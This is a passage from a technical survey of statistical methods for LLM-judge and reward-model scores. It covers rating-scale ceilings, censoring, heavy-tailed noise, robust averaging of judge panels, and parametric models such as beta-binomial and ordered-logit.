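| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7 | 51.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1–5 | 32.5 | 42.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1–10 | 42.6 | 22.9 | 34.5 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

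The finer scale reduced ties but barely improved agreement with GPT-4. Across all twelve judges, the average share of ties fell from 53% on the five-point scale to 36% on the ten-point scale. Of the ties that disappeared, about nine percentage points became agreements and eight became disagreements, so the extra steps seem to have added mostly noise. If a coin toss settles the remaining ties, the finer scale raises average agreement by only 0.6 points, and it doesn't improve agreement for five of the judges.

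A better statistical model cannot separate tied answers either. Two people who answer every question correctly have identical data, so any model has to give them the same estimate. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows the effect with simulated exams. As the test-takers became more able, the share with a perfect score rose from 0.2% to 24.7%. Within the top fifth, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability fell from 0.545 to 0.276 with a standard unbounded model and from 0.537 to 0.281 with a bounded one. The number of distinct estimates in that group fell from nearly 370 to about 43 with both models.

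Judges have an advantage over exams here, because the probability-weighted mean can differ between items given the same rating. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, however, average accuracy rose by at most five percentage points when this mean replaced written ten-point ratings with ties broken at random. The gain also depends on the judge following the instruction to write only a number, and Prometheus did not follow it.

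### Unequal steps

Averaging ratings, or fitting a normal distribution to them, assumes that the step from 4 to 5 is the same difference in quality as the step from 2 to 3. But a judge may give a 5 only to exceptional answers. Suppose that ratings of 2, 4 and 5 correspond to true qualities of 1, 3 and 6. System A gets fives for half of its answers and twos for the other half, while system B gets only fours. B then has a higher mean rating than A (4 against 3.5) even though its mean quality is lower (3 against 3.5).

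In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) warn about such reversals. Citing Liddell and Kruschke, they argue that treating ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers distorts estimated effects, and that more data cannot correct the distortion. Their own model estimates the boundaries between ratings from the data. A later section covers this model and others that account for the rating scale.

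Changing the scale can change judges' scores by more than relabeling would, which is direct evidence that judges don't use numbers like the marks on a ruler. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) had judges rate the same answers from 1 to 5 and from 0.74 to 1.48, then converted both sets of scores to a scale from 0 to 100. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B, 51.1% of the scores moved by more than 10 points and 10.2% by more than 20. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 16.7% and 2.5%. Some movement is unavoidable because ratings from 1 to 5 are 25 points apart on the converted scale, so rounding alone can shift a score by up to 12.5 points, but it can't explain the moves of more than 20.

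*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports effects of similar size in text scoring more generally. Changing one element of the rating scale, such as its range, shifted scores by about a tenth of the scale and moved about 20% of texts into a different category.

### How the ends of a scale can imitate bias

Audits of LLM judges often compare changes in scores. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a judge rewards confident wording more in system B's answers than in system A's. The auditor rewrites both systems' answers in a confident tone, measures how much each average score rises and subtracts A's rise from B's. This difference-in-differences is meant to cancel out any initial difference in quality between the systems.

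Now suppose the judge has no such bias, and confident wording would add one point to either system's score if the scale had no upper limit.

| | Before, no upper end | After, no upper end | Before, recorded | After, recorded | Recorded rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| System B | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The judge appears to give system B a half-point bonus only because the scale records 5.5 as 5. Statisticians call this censoring, because a recorded 5 means only that the score was at least 5. The example uses one value per system, but the bonus is still 0.42 points if the uncensored scores are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. A larger sample would make this false bonus more statistically significant.

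Censoring also puts systems of uneven quality at a disadvantage. If two systems' uncensored scores both average 5, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, their recorded averages on a 1–5 scale would be 4.60 and 4.22.

*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, shows how much this can matter. Each of its preregistered tests subtracts a system's score in control conversations from its score in treatment conversations. A low score means that the chatbot maintained healthy boundaries. The researchers repeated the whole analysis with a second judge, which rarely gave the lowest score of 0.

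| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, all conversation turns | 0.600 | 1.259 |
| Mean score, control conversations | 0.289 | 1.207 |
| Significant results in the first set of 8 tests | 6 | 4 |
| Negative effects among 24 finer comparisons | 1 | 8 |

Judge B rarely gave a 0, which raised the control scores and left less room for a difference. The effects shrank or reversed mainly for Anthropic's Claude models, whose control scores had been lowest. With judge B, both Claude models appeared to behave better in the treatment conversations than in the control ones on all three dimensions. A floor can shrink a difference to zero but cannot reverse it, so the reversals probably have another cause as well. *CoMPASS* tentatively attributes them to a clause in the grading instructions that judge B applied too widely. The two judges still ranked the systems in almost the same order, with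 a rank correlation of 0.98, so the study keeps the ranking but treats the effect sizes as specific to judge A.

Rounding can produce false differences even in the middle of a scale. Suppose an answer's unrounded score is 3.3, and confident wording and added length each add 0.3. The unrounded scores are 3.3 with neither feature, 3.6 with either one and 3.9 with both, which round to 3, 4 and 4. After rounding, each feature appears to add a full point on its own and nothing when the other is present, although it adds 0.3 to the unrounded score in both cases.

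In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested how often this misleads an audit. They used language models' questionnaire answers about fictional people rather than judge scores, but the statistical problem is the same. They built 150 data sets in which no two personal attributes interacted and searched 738 subgroups in each. Their method, designed to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of data sets, flagged an average of 0.09 subgroups per data set when the answers were continuous. When they rounded the answers to a rating scale, it raised a false alarm in 20% of data sets, and the published alternatives each did so in at least 73%.

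Censoring matters more when more scores are at the ends of the scale. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of people's policy attitudes, checked its results with a Tobit model, which treats the highest rating as "this high or higher" and the lowest as "this low or lower". For one question in its first experiment, fewer than 1% of participants chose the highest rating, and the estimated effect changed only from 0.12 to 0.13. In its second experiment, the treatment raised the share of highest ratings by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones.

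A suspicious pattern near the top of a scale can have causes other than the scale itself. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied how earlier scores influence a judge and found that ratings tended to fall. A ceiling could produce this, because a rating near 5 has more room to move down than up. Across 160 combinations of model and task, the drops did tend to be larger near the ceiling. But ratings also fell by an average of 0.23 points (95% range 0.10 to 0.34) on tasks away from the ceiling, and after adjustment, the size of the shift was practically unrelated to the distance from it.

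## What changes when a few scores are extreme?

On a scale from 1 to 5, a single rating can be wrong by at most 4 points. Reward-model scores, log-odds and numbers from faulty software have no such limit, so one score can outweigh all the others.

### Heavy tails and where they come from

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its center. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. In the definition that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use in *Catastrophic Goodhart*,

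e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

The tail of a normal distribution shrinks too fast to meet this condition. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with 10,000 from a heavy-tailed one. The normal draws spanned less than 10 units, while the heavy-tailed draws included values around 400.

A score on a finite scale cannot have a heavy tail in this sense, because no score can exceed the maximum. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which rates the severity of language models' errors on a scale with eight positive steps, uses the term more loosely. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed when high scores become rare more slowly than they would under an exponential distribution, which is true for 17 of the 21 models it studies.

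Extreme values can come from a reward model or from the program that extracts the score from a judge's reply. If ratings should be at most 10 but the judge writes "85 out of 100", the program may record 85.

Log-odds are a less obvious source of extreme scores. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 become log-odds of 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2, so each additional nine adds about 2.3, and a probability of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds. Suppose four wordings of a prompt give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9999. The average probability is 0.925, but the average log-odds are 3.95, which correspond to a probability of 0.981. The difference arises because the fourth wording contributes more to the log-odds average than the other three combined.

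A logit transform can therefore turn a ceiling into a long tail, though not necessarily a heavy one. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, model scores near a maximum of 1 by assuming that a share u^(1/κ) of them lies within a distance u of it. A larger κ means more crowding at the top. Near the top, log-odds are approximately −ln(1 − p), so under this assumption

P(log-odds > x) ≈ e^(−x/κ)

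This tail is exponential, which is longer than a normal distribution's but not heavy by the strict definition. The transform 1/(1 − p), which turns 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000, does produce a heavy tail.

The logit transform can also remove an apparent heavy tail. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored 30,000 texts from each of four language models with a classifier that outputs the probability that a text is toxic. The tail index is positive for a heavy tail, zero for an exponential-like tail and negative for a tail with a finite end. It was between 0.91 and 1.21 for the top 5% of the probabilities, and between −0.18 and 0 for the top 1% after conversion to log-odds.

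The index's positive values probably come more from the bottom of the scale than from the ceiling at 1, which Zhou blames for the misleading result. A ceiling alone pushes the index toward −1. Most of the texts had probabilities well below 0.01, where a probability is roughly *e* to the power of its log-odds, and this exponential stretches the upper tail.

### An exceptional answer or an exceptional error?

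If a judge's scores average 0 and one answer gets a 10, we can't tell from the score alone whether the answer is exceptional or the score has an unusually large error. The Normal-Normal model keeps the same share b of every score's distance from the average, however extreme the score is.

The table compares it with two alternatives. Latent scores and noise each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 throughout. The heavy-tailed distribution is Student's t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a variance of 1. The last three columns give the posterior mean.

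| Observed score | Both normal | Heavy-tailed noise | Heavy-tailed latent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 | 9.58 |

The models roughly agree at a score of 2, but at 10 one alternative discards almost the whole score and the other keeps almost all of it. The Normal-Normal model gives 5 for a score of 10 whichever alternative is correct, because it uses only the two variances.

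Heavy-tailed noise also changes the ranking. The estimates fall from 1.24 to 0.42 as the observed score rises from 2 to 10, so the answer with the highest score ranks last. When the noise is normal and equally large for every answer, a higher score never lowers the estimate. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds for any prior as long as the logarithm of the noise density is concave, meaning it never curves upward. The normal distribution meets this condition, but Student's t does not.

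Philip Dawid studied this problem in *Posterior Expectations for Large Observations* (1973). Under suitable conditions, as an observation grows, the posterior returns to the prior if the noise has the heavier tail, and follows the observation if the prior does. Later authors call this the resolution of conflict between prior and data. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) recommends heavy-tailed priors when the data deserve more trust than the prior.

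If both tails are equally heavy, the posterior favours neither the prior nor the observed score. When both distributions are Student's t and the observed score is 10, the posterior has one peak near 0 and another near 10. Its mean is 5, as in the Normal-Normal model, but the density at 5 is only about a fortieth of the density at the peaks. The Normal-Normal 95% range, 3.6 to 6.4, lies between the two peaks.

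Several scores of the same answer make the choice easier, because the ordinary ones show which score is out of line. *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) proves that, with sufficiently heavy-tailed noise, the posterior approaches the one based on the ordinary observations alone as the outliers move away. Six ordinary observations are enough to reject five outliers on each side. *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression* (2016) finds that Student's t noise does not guarantee complete rejection when the size of the noise also has to be estimated.

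### When quality itself has a limit

True quality often has an upper limit even when the score does not. A program either passes its tests or fails them, while a reward model can give it any score. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and that wrong answers score 0 on average and correct ones score 1. How likely is an answer with a score of 10 to be correct?

With normal noise of variance 1, the probability exceeds 99.99%. With Laplace noise of scale 1, which has exponential tails, it is 73% for any score above 1. With the heavy-tailed noise from the table, it is 60%, compared with 86% at a score of 2 and 51% at a score of 100. Under this noise, an error of 100 is almost as plausible as an error of 99, so a score of 100 provides little evidence about which answers are correct.

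Gui and colleagues prove the general version of this result and apply it to best-of-N selection, in which a program generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. As N grows, the winner is more likely to have an extreme score. With normal noise, the winner's expected quality approaches the maximum. With Laplace noise, it levels off below the maximum, and with heavy-tailed noise, it eventually falls back to the expected quality of a randomly chosen answer.

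These results assume that the noise is independent of quality. If bad answers have the noisiest scores, the top-scoring answer can be worse than a random choice, even with normally distributed noise.

The same study then examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of the scores were correct at least as often as average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, choosing the top-scoring program out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points compared with choosing at random. This shows that extreme scores can mislead, but it doesn't show that heavy-tailed noise is the reason, because noise that depends on an answer's quality would produce the same pattern.

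### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in a reward is heavy-tailed, training can bring a model to an arbitrarily high average reward without improving its answers, even while the model stays close to its original behavior. If the error is light-tailed and independent of answer quality, stronger optimization improves the answers.

Kwa and colleagues then measured the rewards from two models that are now old, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's rewards for 30,000 random strings of tokens. Starling's rewards for random strings were ambiguous. A search for texts with unusually high rewards reached only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the tails were probably light.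 However, they didn't measure the errors, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

Later measurements are scarce and hard to compare with these. Hsu and colleagues estimated a separate tail index for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they had first rescaled the rewards to between 0 and 1, so a "heavy tail" in their results means many answers close to the maximum, not a few far beyond the rest. Other recent work doesn't test how heavy the tail is. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) measures the mean and standard deviation of the highest rewards but assumes the tail has a normal shape, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) creates heavy tails by transforming rewards or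 adding noise.

Tail estimates also need a lot of data. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou found that disturbing a model's inputs raised the tail index by 0.28, and a standard test found no problem with the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes at least 1,570 extreme scores from each, or about 31,400 prompts if the top 5% count as extreme.

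Gui and colleagues suggest that users who have labelled answers check the tail by plotting, for each score x, the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above x. The curve bends downward if the noise is normal, becomes a straight line if the tail is exponential and flattens out if the tail is heavy. The plot can't show how the tail behaves beyond the most extreme scores in the sample.

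### Averages that resist outliers

Most users only want an average that a single bad score cannot ruin. Suppose five runs of a judge on a ten-point scale produce 7, 7, 8, 8 and 100, where the 100 is a parsing error. The mean is 26. Several other averages stay close to the four valid scores:

- The median is the middle score, 8.
- A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of scores at each end. Without the lowest and the highest score, the mean is 7.67.
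- The median of means splits the scores into groups at random, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. With groups of two, two and one, it is 7.5 or 8, depending on the split.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. For single numbers it equals the median, but it also works when a judge rates several qualities at once.

These averages are less precise than the mean when no scores are extreme. The table gives the increase in variance for independent scores with normal noise.

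| Average | Result for 7, 7, 8, 8, 100 | Bad scores it always withstands, out of five | Extra variance with clean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 26 | 0 | none |
| Trimmed mean, one score dropped at each end | 7.67 | 1 | 14% |
| Median of means, three groups | 7.5 or 8 | 1 | 35% (equal groups) |
| Median | 8 | 2 | 43% |

The trimmed mean takes the least computation of the three, but the user must decide in advance how many scores to drop. The median of means is mainly useful with many scores, since each group needs several scores for a stable average.

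On a short rating scale, the median also creates ties that the mean would break. For example, ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and of 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 both have a median of 4. The median can discard real disagreement too. If three judges give an answer a 5 and two give it a 1 because they noticed a factual error, the median is 5 and the mean is 3.4.

### RoPoLL: a robust panel of judges

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) combines the scores of a panel of LLM judges with the geometric median instead of the usual mean. It describes each judge with the Huber contamination model. With probability 1 − α, judge i gives a score that is correct on average, and with probability α its score comes from an arbitrary distribution Q. If all judges have the same α and Q has mean m, the panel's mean differs from the true score y by α(m − y) on average.

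Adding judges does not reduce this error. If the true score is 4 and each judge has a 10% chance of a failed parse that the software records as 0, the panel's mean is on average 0.4 too low, whether the panel has three judges or 300. Acharya and colleagues prove that the error of the mean has no upper limit, but their proof assumes that faulty scores can be arbitrarily large. On a scale from 0 to 4, a 10% failure rate can shift the mean by at most 0.4 on average.

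The method finds the geometric median by starting from the mean and repeatedly computing a weighted average, where each judge's weight is 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate. A distant judge soon has little influence. The result stays within bounds as long as fewer than half of the judges fail, so at most one judge in a panel of three can fail.

Acharya and colleagues ran their tests with panels of three drawn from 13 open-weight judges, on answers that already had reference scores from either people or GPT-4. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the judges' scores with artificial errors and measured the root-mean-square error against the reference scores.

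| Artificial error | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| All zeros, as after a failed parse | errors differ by at most 0.3 |
| Mirror image of the reference score | errors differ by at most 0.3 |
| Each quality gets the lowest or highest score at random | error of 1.18 against 1.45, with 30% of scores replaced |
| Heavy-tailed values far outside the scale | error of 9.2 against 4,951, with 40% of scores replaced |

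The last row shows the largest gain but matters least in practice, because scores with an error of 9.2 are still useless on a scale from 0 to 4. Rejecting scores outside that range would have worked better than either average. The geometric median did so badly because, with 40% of scores replaced, about 35% of the answers had at least two of their three judge scores replaced.

The random-extremes test is more informative because its errors stay within the scale, so a range check would miss them. In that test, the geometric median also beat the separate medians of each quality, which cannot detect an unusual combination of scores. With no artificial errors, the geometric median was at most 6.4% less accurate than the mean, and typically about 1% less accurate. The mean was slightly better when the added errors were normally distributed and centered on the reference score.

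Natural parsing failures were much rarer than most of the artificial ones. They averaged 0.6% on one set of answers and 3.4% on another, although the smallest judge's rate on the second set was 33%. At such rates, recording a failed parse as missing instead of as zero would remove most of the problem without a new averaging method. Acharya and colleagues say the most important next step is a large test on natural failures.

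The geometric median also cannot correct errors that most of the panel shares. The average correlations between the judges' scores were 0.49 to 0.71, so a panel of three provided only about as much information as one and a half independent judges.

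## Can a transformation or another parametric model solve the problem?

A parametric model describes each distribution with a few numbers. It can estimate how far to shrink a score and how wide its range should be, even when every answer has only two or three scores. Robust averages limit the damage from a few bad scores but don't provide either estimate. The Normal-Normal model is parametric, and its problems with probabilities and ratings come mostly from assuming a normal distribution on a scale that doesn't suit one. A user can change the scale or the distribution and keep the rest of the approach.

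### Models for scores between 0 and 1

The logit-normal model converts probabilities to log-odds and applies the Normal-Normal model there:

fᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

ln(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)) given fᵢ ~ N(fᵢ, σ²)

Suppose that the latent log-odds have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that an answer scores 0.97. Its log-odds are 3.48 and the share kept is 0.8, so the posterior has a mean of 3.08 and a standard deviation of 0.45. On the probability scale, the median is 0.956 and the 95% range runs from 0.90 to 0.98. The posterior puts no probability above 1, and the noise shrinks near the ends of the scale, as it should.

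The model still assumes that the noise in log-odds is symmetric and equally large at every level. Converting the mean log-odds back to a probability also gives the median probability rather than the mean. If the log-odds have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the median probability is 0.88 but the mean is 0.78.

The beta model leaves the scores as they are and replaces the normal distribution:

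xᵢ ~ Beta(mᵢφ, (1 − mᵢ)φ), with variance mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) / (φ + 1)

Here mᵢ is the answer's latent score and φ is a precision, so a larger φ means less noise. With φ = 10, the standard deviation is 0.15 at a latent score of 0.5 and 0.05 at 0.97. The distribution can also concentrate near both 0 and 1, as judges' yes-or-no probabilities tend to do. The model's main assumption is a fixed relationship between mean and variance. Its standard deviation is proportional to the square root of m(1 − m), whereas the standard deviation of small logit-normal noise is proportional to m(1 − m), so the two models differ most for scores near 0 and 1.

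### Exact zeros and ones

Both models fail when a score is exactly 0 or 1. The log-odds of 1 are infinite, and the beta density at 1 is usually zero or infinite. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 are common when software rounds probabilities or when the score is the share of runs in which an answer passed.

Clipping replaces scores of exactly 0 or 1 with values just inside the scale, and the result depends on the values chosen. For example, four scores of 0.9 and one of 1 have a plain mean of 0.92. Averaging in log-odds and converting back gives 0.936 if the user clips at 0.99, 0.973 at 0.9999 and 0.989 at 0.999999. Another common fix squeezes all n scores slightly toward the middle, replacing x with (x(n − 1) + 0.5) / n. A perfect score then has log-odds of 5.3 in a data set of 100 scores and 9.9 in one of 10,000, even for the same answer. A zero-one-inflated beta model avoids these adjustments by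 giving exact zeros and ones their own probabilities. However, it treats 1 and 0.999 as different kinds of result, which makes little sense if the 1 is only a rounded 0.9996.

A cleaner solution is to transform only the latent score and choose a distribution for the observed scores that allows 0 and 1. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) does this in optstop, a UK AI Security Institute program for deciding when an evaluation has enough data. The program keeps latent log-odds between −6 and 6 (probabilities of 0.0025 and 0.9975), but it never has to take the log-odds of an observed score.

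### A Gaussian model that beat a better-fitting one

A statistical model that respects the limits of the scale doesn't necessarily give better estimates. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil et al., 2026) estimates a language model's average score on a whole benchmark from its scores on some of the questions. Each score is either 0 or 1 for a wrong or right answer, or the probability that the tested model gives to the correct answer, rather than a judge's grade. But people who use an LLM judge face the same choice between a Gaussian and a logit-normal model.

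Their method uses the scores of other models, called reference models, and groups questions that have the same reference scores. Each group b has a latent ability θ_b. The abilities have a joint normal prior, whose mean for each group is the reference models' average score on that group. The prior strongly correlates the abilities of groups with similar reference scores, so a result on one question also informs the estimates for others. Each observed score is modeled as the group's ability plus normal noise.

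Cordero Encinar and colleagues say that this Gaussian prior is "not the best choice" for bounded scores, because it gives some probability to impossible values. They therefore built an alternative with a normal prior on the log-odds f_b of each ability. For continuous scores, it also assumes normal noise in log-odds. For right-or-wrong scores, it makes the probability of a right answer Λ(f_b), where

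Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability.

The posterior mean of Λ(f) has no exact formula. In the reported comparison, a straight line stands in for the curve:

Λ(f) ≈ Λ(f₀) + Λ(f₀)(1 − Λ(f₀))(f − f₀)

The reference point f₀ comes from an auxiliary Gaussian model of the untransformed scores. The line is accurate only near that point. If Λ(f₀) is 0.9 and f is 2 units higher than f₀, the line gives 1.08 and the curve gives 0.985. So the approximation can produce the impossible values that the transformation was supposed to remove.

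The test used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and measured the root-mean-square error of the estimated benchmark average over 200 random seeds. The Gaussian version had the lower error for both kinds of score, whether the method picked the most informative questions or picked them at random.

Cordero Encinar and colleagues attribute the Gaussian model's better performance to its exact formulas, which make it quick to find the most informative question. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Gaussian model also did better when questions were chosen at random. The straight-line approximation probably contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the logit-normal model.

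A Gaussian model can also do well at this task because its posterior mean is the linear estimate with the smallest expected squared error for any distributions with the assumed means, variances and correlations, even if they aren't normal. The target was also an average of untransformed scores, which barely changes if a score is 0.9999 instead of 0.99. In log-odds, that gap is about as large as the one between 0.5 and 0.99, so a model that describes the scores more faithfully can still be fitting differences that barely affect the average.

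The result is therefore good evidence for using a Gaussian model to estimate averages. It provides little evidence about 95% ranges for single items, because they depend on the shape of the distribution and the comparison didn't test them.

The same study tried a beta model with separate parameters for each question. In 11 of 12 tests with continuous scores, its error was higher than that of a plain average of randomly chosen questions. This is weak evidence against the beta distribution, because fitting so many parameters requires scores from hundreds or thousands of reference models, and the tests had far fewer on most benchmarks.

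### Repeated pass/fail verdicts

When a judge gives k pass/fail verdicts on the same answer, the number of passes S is a count, and the beta-binomial model describes it directly:

θ ~ Beta(α, β)

S given θ ~ Binomial(k, θ)

P(S = s) = C(k, s) · B(s + α, k − s + β) / B(α, β)

Here θ is the answer's long-run pass rate, C(k, s) is the number of ways to choose s verdicts out of k, and B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. The posterior mean is (α + s) / (α + β + k). If α = 4 and β = 1, the average pass rate is 0.8, and an answer that passes all five times gets an estimate of 0.9 with a 95% range from 0.66 to 0.997. The Normal-Normal model would treat the same five verdicts as free of error because they are unanimous.

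A normal prior on the log-odds of θ can replace the beta prior, and the choice seems to make little difference to the estimates. Pilditch compared the two on 675 data sets simulated from a beta-binomial model. For true pass rates between 0.1 and 0.9, both had an average absolute bias of 0.022 and equally wide intervals. However, sampling with the beta prior produced 120 times as many numerical errors, so optstop uses the normal prior.

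Both models' 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, probably because the intervals describe the average for the tested items, while the simulation compared them with the average for the whole population of items. In this simulation, differences between items and randomness within items contribute equally to the error. An interval that leaves out half the variance covers the true rate 82% of the time instead of 94%, which is close to Pilditch's result. When the true rate was exactly 0 or 1, no interval contained it, although the estimates were off by less than 0.01 on average.

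The beta-binomial model assumes that verdicts on the same answer are independent once θ is known, and that a single beta distribution describes all the answers. Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, found that one beta distribution wasn't enough. They counted how many of up to 11 judges gave the correct verdict on each question, and the counts clustered near zero and near the total number of judges.

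A plain binomial model uses the same accuracy for every question, so it overstates the benefit of voting when judges tend to get the same questions wrong. If each judge is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 11 is wrong only 8% of the time. If all the judges are right on the same 70% of the questions and wrong on the rest, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, whatever the size of the panel. In tests by Qu and colleagues, the real error rate stayed roughly level as panels grew.

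They therefore mix two beta-binomial distributions, one for easy questions and one for hard ones:

P(S = s) = w · BB(s; k, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) · BB(s; k, α₂, β₂)

With about 50 labelled questions per data set, the mixture's estimates of the majority vote's error rate missed the true rate by an average of 6.4 to 8.6 percentage points across 11 data sets, depending on the judge model. The plain binomial's estimates missed by 9.8 to 15.0 points. The mixture was more accurate in 51 of the 55 combinations of judge model and data set.

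The gain probably comes more from having two groups of questions than from the beta distributions. The fitting procedure sets α + β equal to the number of verdicts assigned to each group. With 25 questions in a group and 11 judges, that sum is 275, so the variance of the counts within the group is only about 4% larger than a binomial's. The procedure also assigns questions to groups by evaluating a beta density at S/k, which fails for unanimous panels, where S/k is 0 or 1. Using the beta-binomial probabilities for this step would avoid the problem.

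### Ratings as sections of a latent scale

Ordered-logit models treat a rating as a coarse reading of an unbounded latent score η. Cut-points divide the latent scale into one section per rating, and the judge's noise decides which section a reading falls into:

P(rating ≤ k) = Λ(c_k − η)

A five-point scale has four cut-points. If these are −3, −2, 0 and 2, three answers with evenly spaced latent scores get the following rating probabilities:

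| Latent score η | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 4.94 |

The first two-point step in η raises the mean rating by 0.74 and the second by only 0.27. The two improvements are equal on the η scale, so in an analysis of η the ceiling would not appear as a difference between systems. The data determine the spacing of the cut-points, so the steps between ratings need not be equal either.

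The model assumes that the cut-points and the spread of the noise are the same for every answer. It fits an answer badly if the answer gets a 1 in half of its runs and a 5 in the other half, unless the middle ratings are rare for all answers. Perfect scores also remain a problem, because if every rating of an answer is a 5, the best-fitting η is infinite and only a prior keeps the estimate finite.

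The graded-response model, which comes from the statistics of exams, adds a factor for how sharply ratings respond to quality. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) give each version p of a judge's prompt its own factor α_p and its own cut-points β_pk, while answer j has the same latent score θⱼ under all of them:

P(rating ≥ k) = Λ(α_p(θⱼ − β_pk))

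They tested seven judges on text and image tasks, using an original prompt and three slightly altered versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. One of their measures, marginal reliability, is the variance of the estimated latent scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average posterior variance. They regard values above 0.7 as acceptable. Another measure is how much the link between ratings and latent scores changes from prompt to prompt.

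No judge met the standard for both measures on every criterion. For the yes-or-no question of whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, reliability was only 0.34 to 0.53. For three other criteria, replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised reliability to at least 0.90 with every judge. A seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

High reliability here means only that the prompts agree on which answers are better. On the image tasks, reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, yet the judges' ratings barely correlated with human ratings.

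Some judges never used certain ratings, and the model cannot estimate a cut-point without data on both sides of it. A judge that gives only 3, 4 and 5 has two cut-points instead of four, so its parameters aren't comparable with those of a judge that uses the full scale. Choi and colleagues compare the latent scores instead. But they fit each judge separately, with a prior that centres its latent scores on zero, so this comparison misses most of a judge's general leniency, which ends up in its cut-points.

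### Separating the judge from the answer

Comparing leniency requires one model for all the judges. The many-facet Rasch model, which Katoch and colleagues recommend for leaderboards, describes the odds of a rating of k against the rating just below it:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ_n − δ_p − α_r − τ_k

Here θ_n is the ability of system n, δ_p the difficulty of prompt p, α_r the severity of judge r and τ_k the threshold for rating k. A judge whose severity is 1 unit lower than another's has 2.7 times the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring ratings, for every answer. The model subtracts this difference before comparing systems.

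Subtracting judge severity works only if the judges' assignments overlap. If one judge grades only system A and another grades only system B, it is impossible to tell from the scores whether one system is better or its judge is more lenient. The model also treats severity as a constant shift, so it doesn't capture leniency that a judge shows only toward its own company's models. For pairwise comparisons, Katoch and colleagues add a term for that kind of favouritism.

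In simulated leaderboards of 30 systems, with six ways of scheduling comparisons, a joint model of ratings and pairwise choices usually came closer to the true ranking than win rates or average scores did, particularly when systems met different opponents or judges. On real data from MT-Bench, correcting the pairwise results for judge effects reversed the order of about one pair of systems in ten. The correction therefore matters, but there was no independent ranking to check whether it was right.

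Bridge, a method by Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, links a judge's latent scale to a human one. Both sets of ratings follow ordered-logit models with separate cut-points, and the two latent scores are related by

Z_judge = β · Z_human + γ · X

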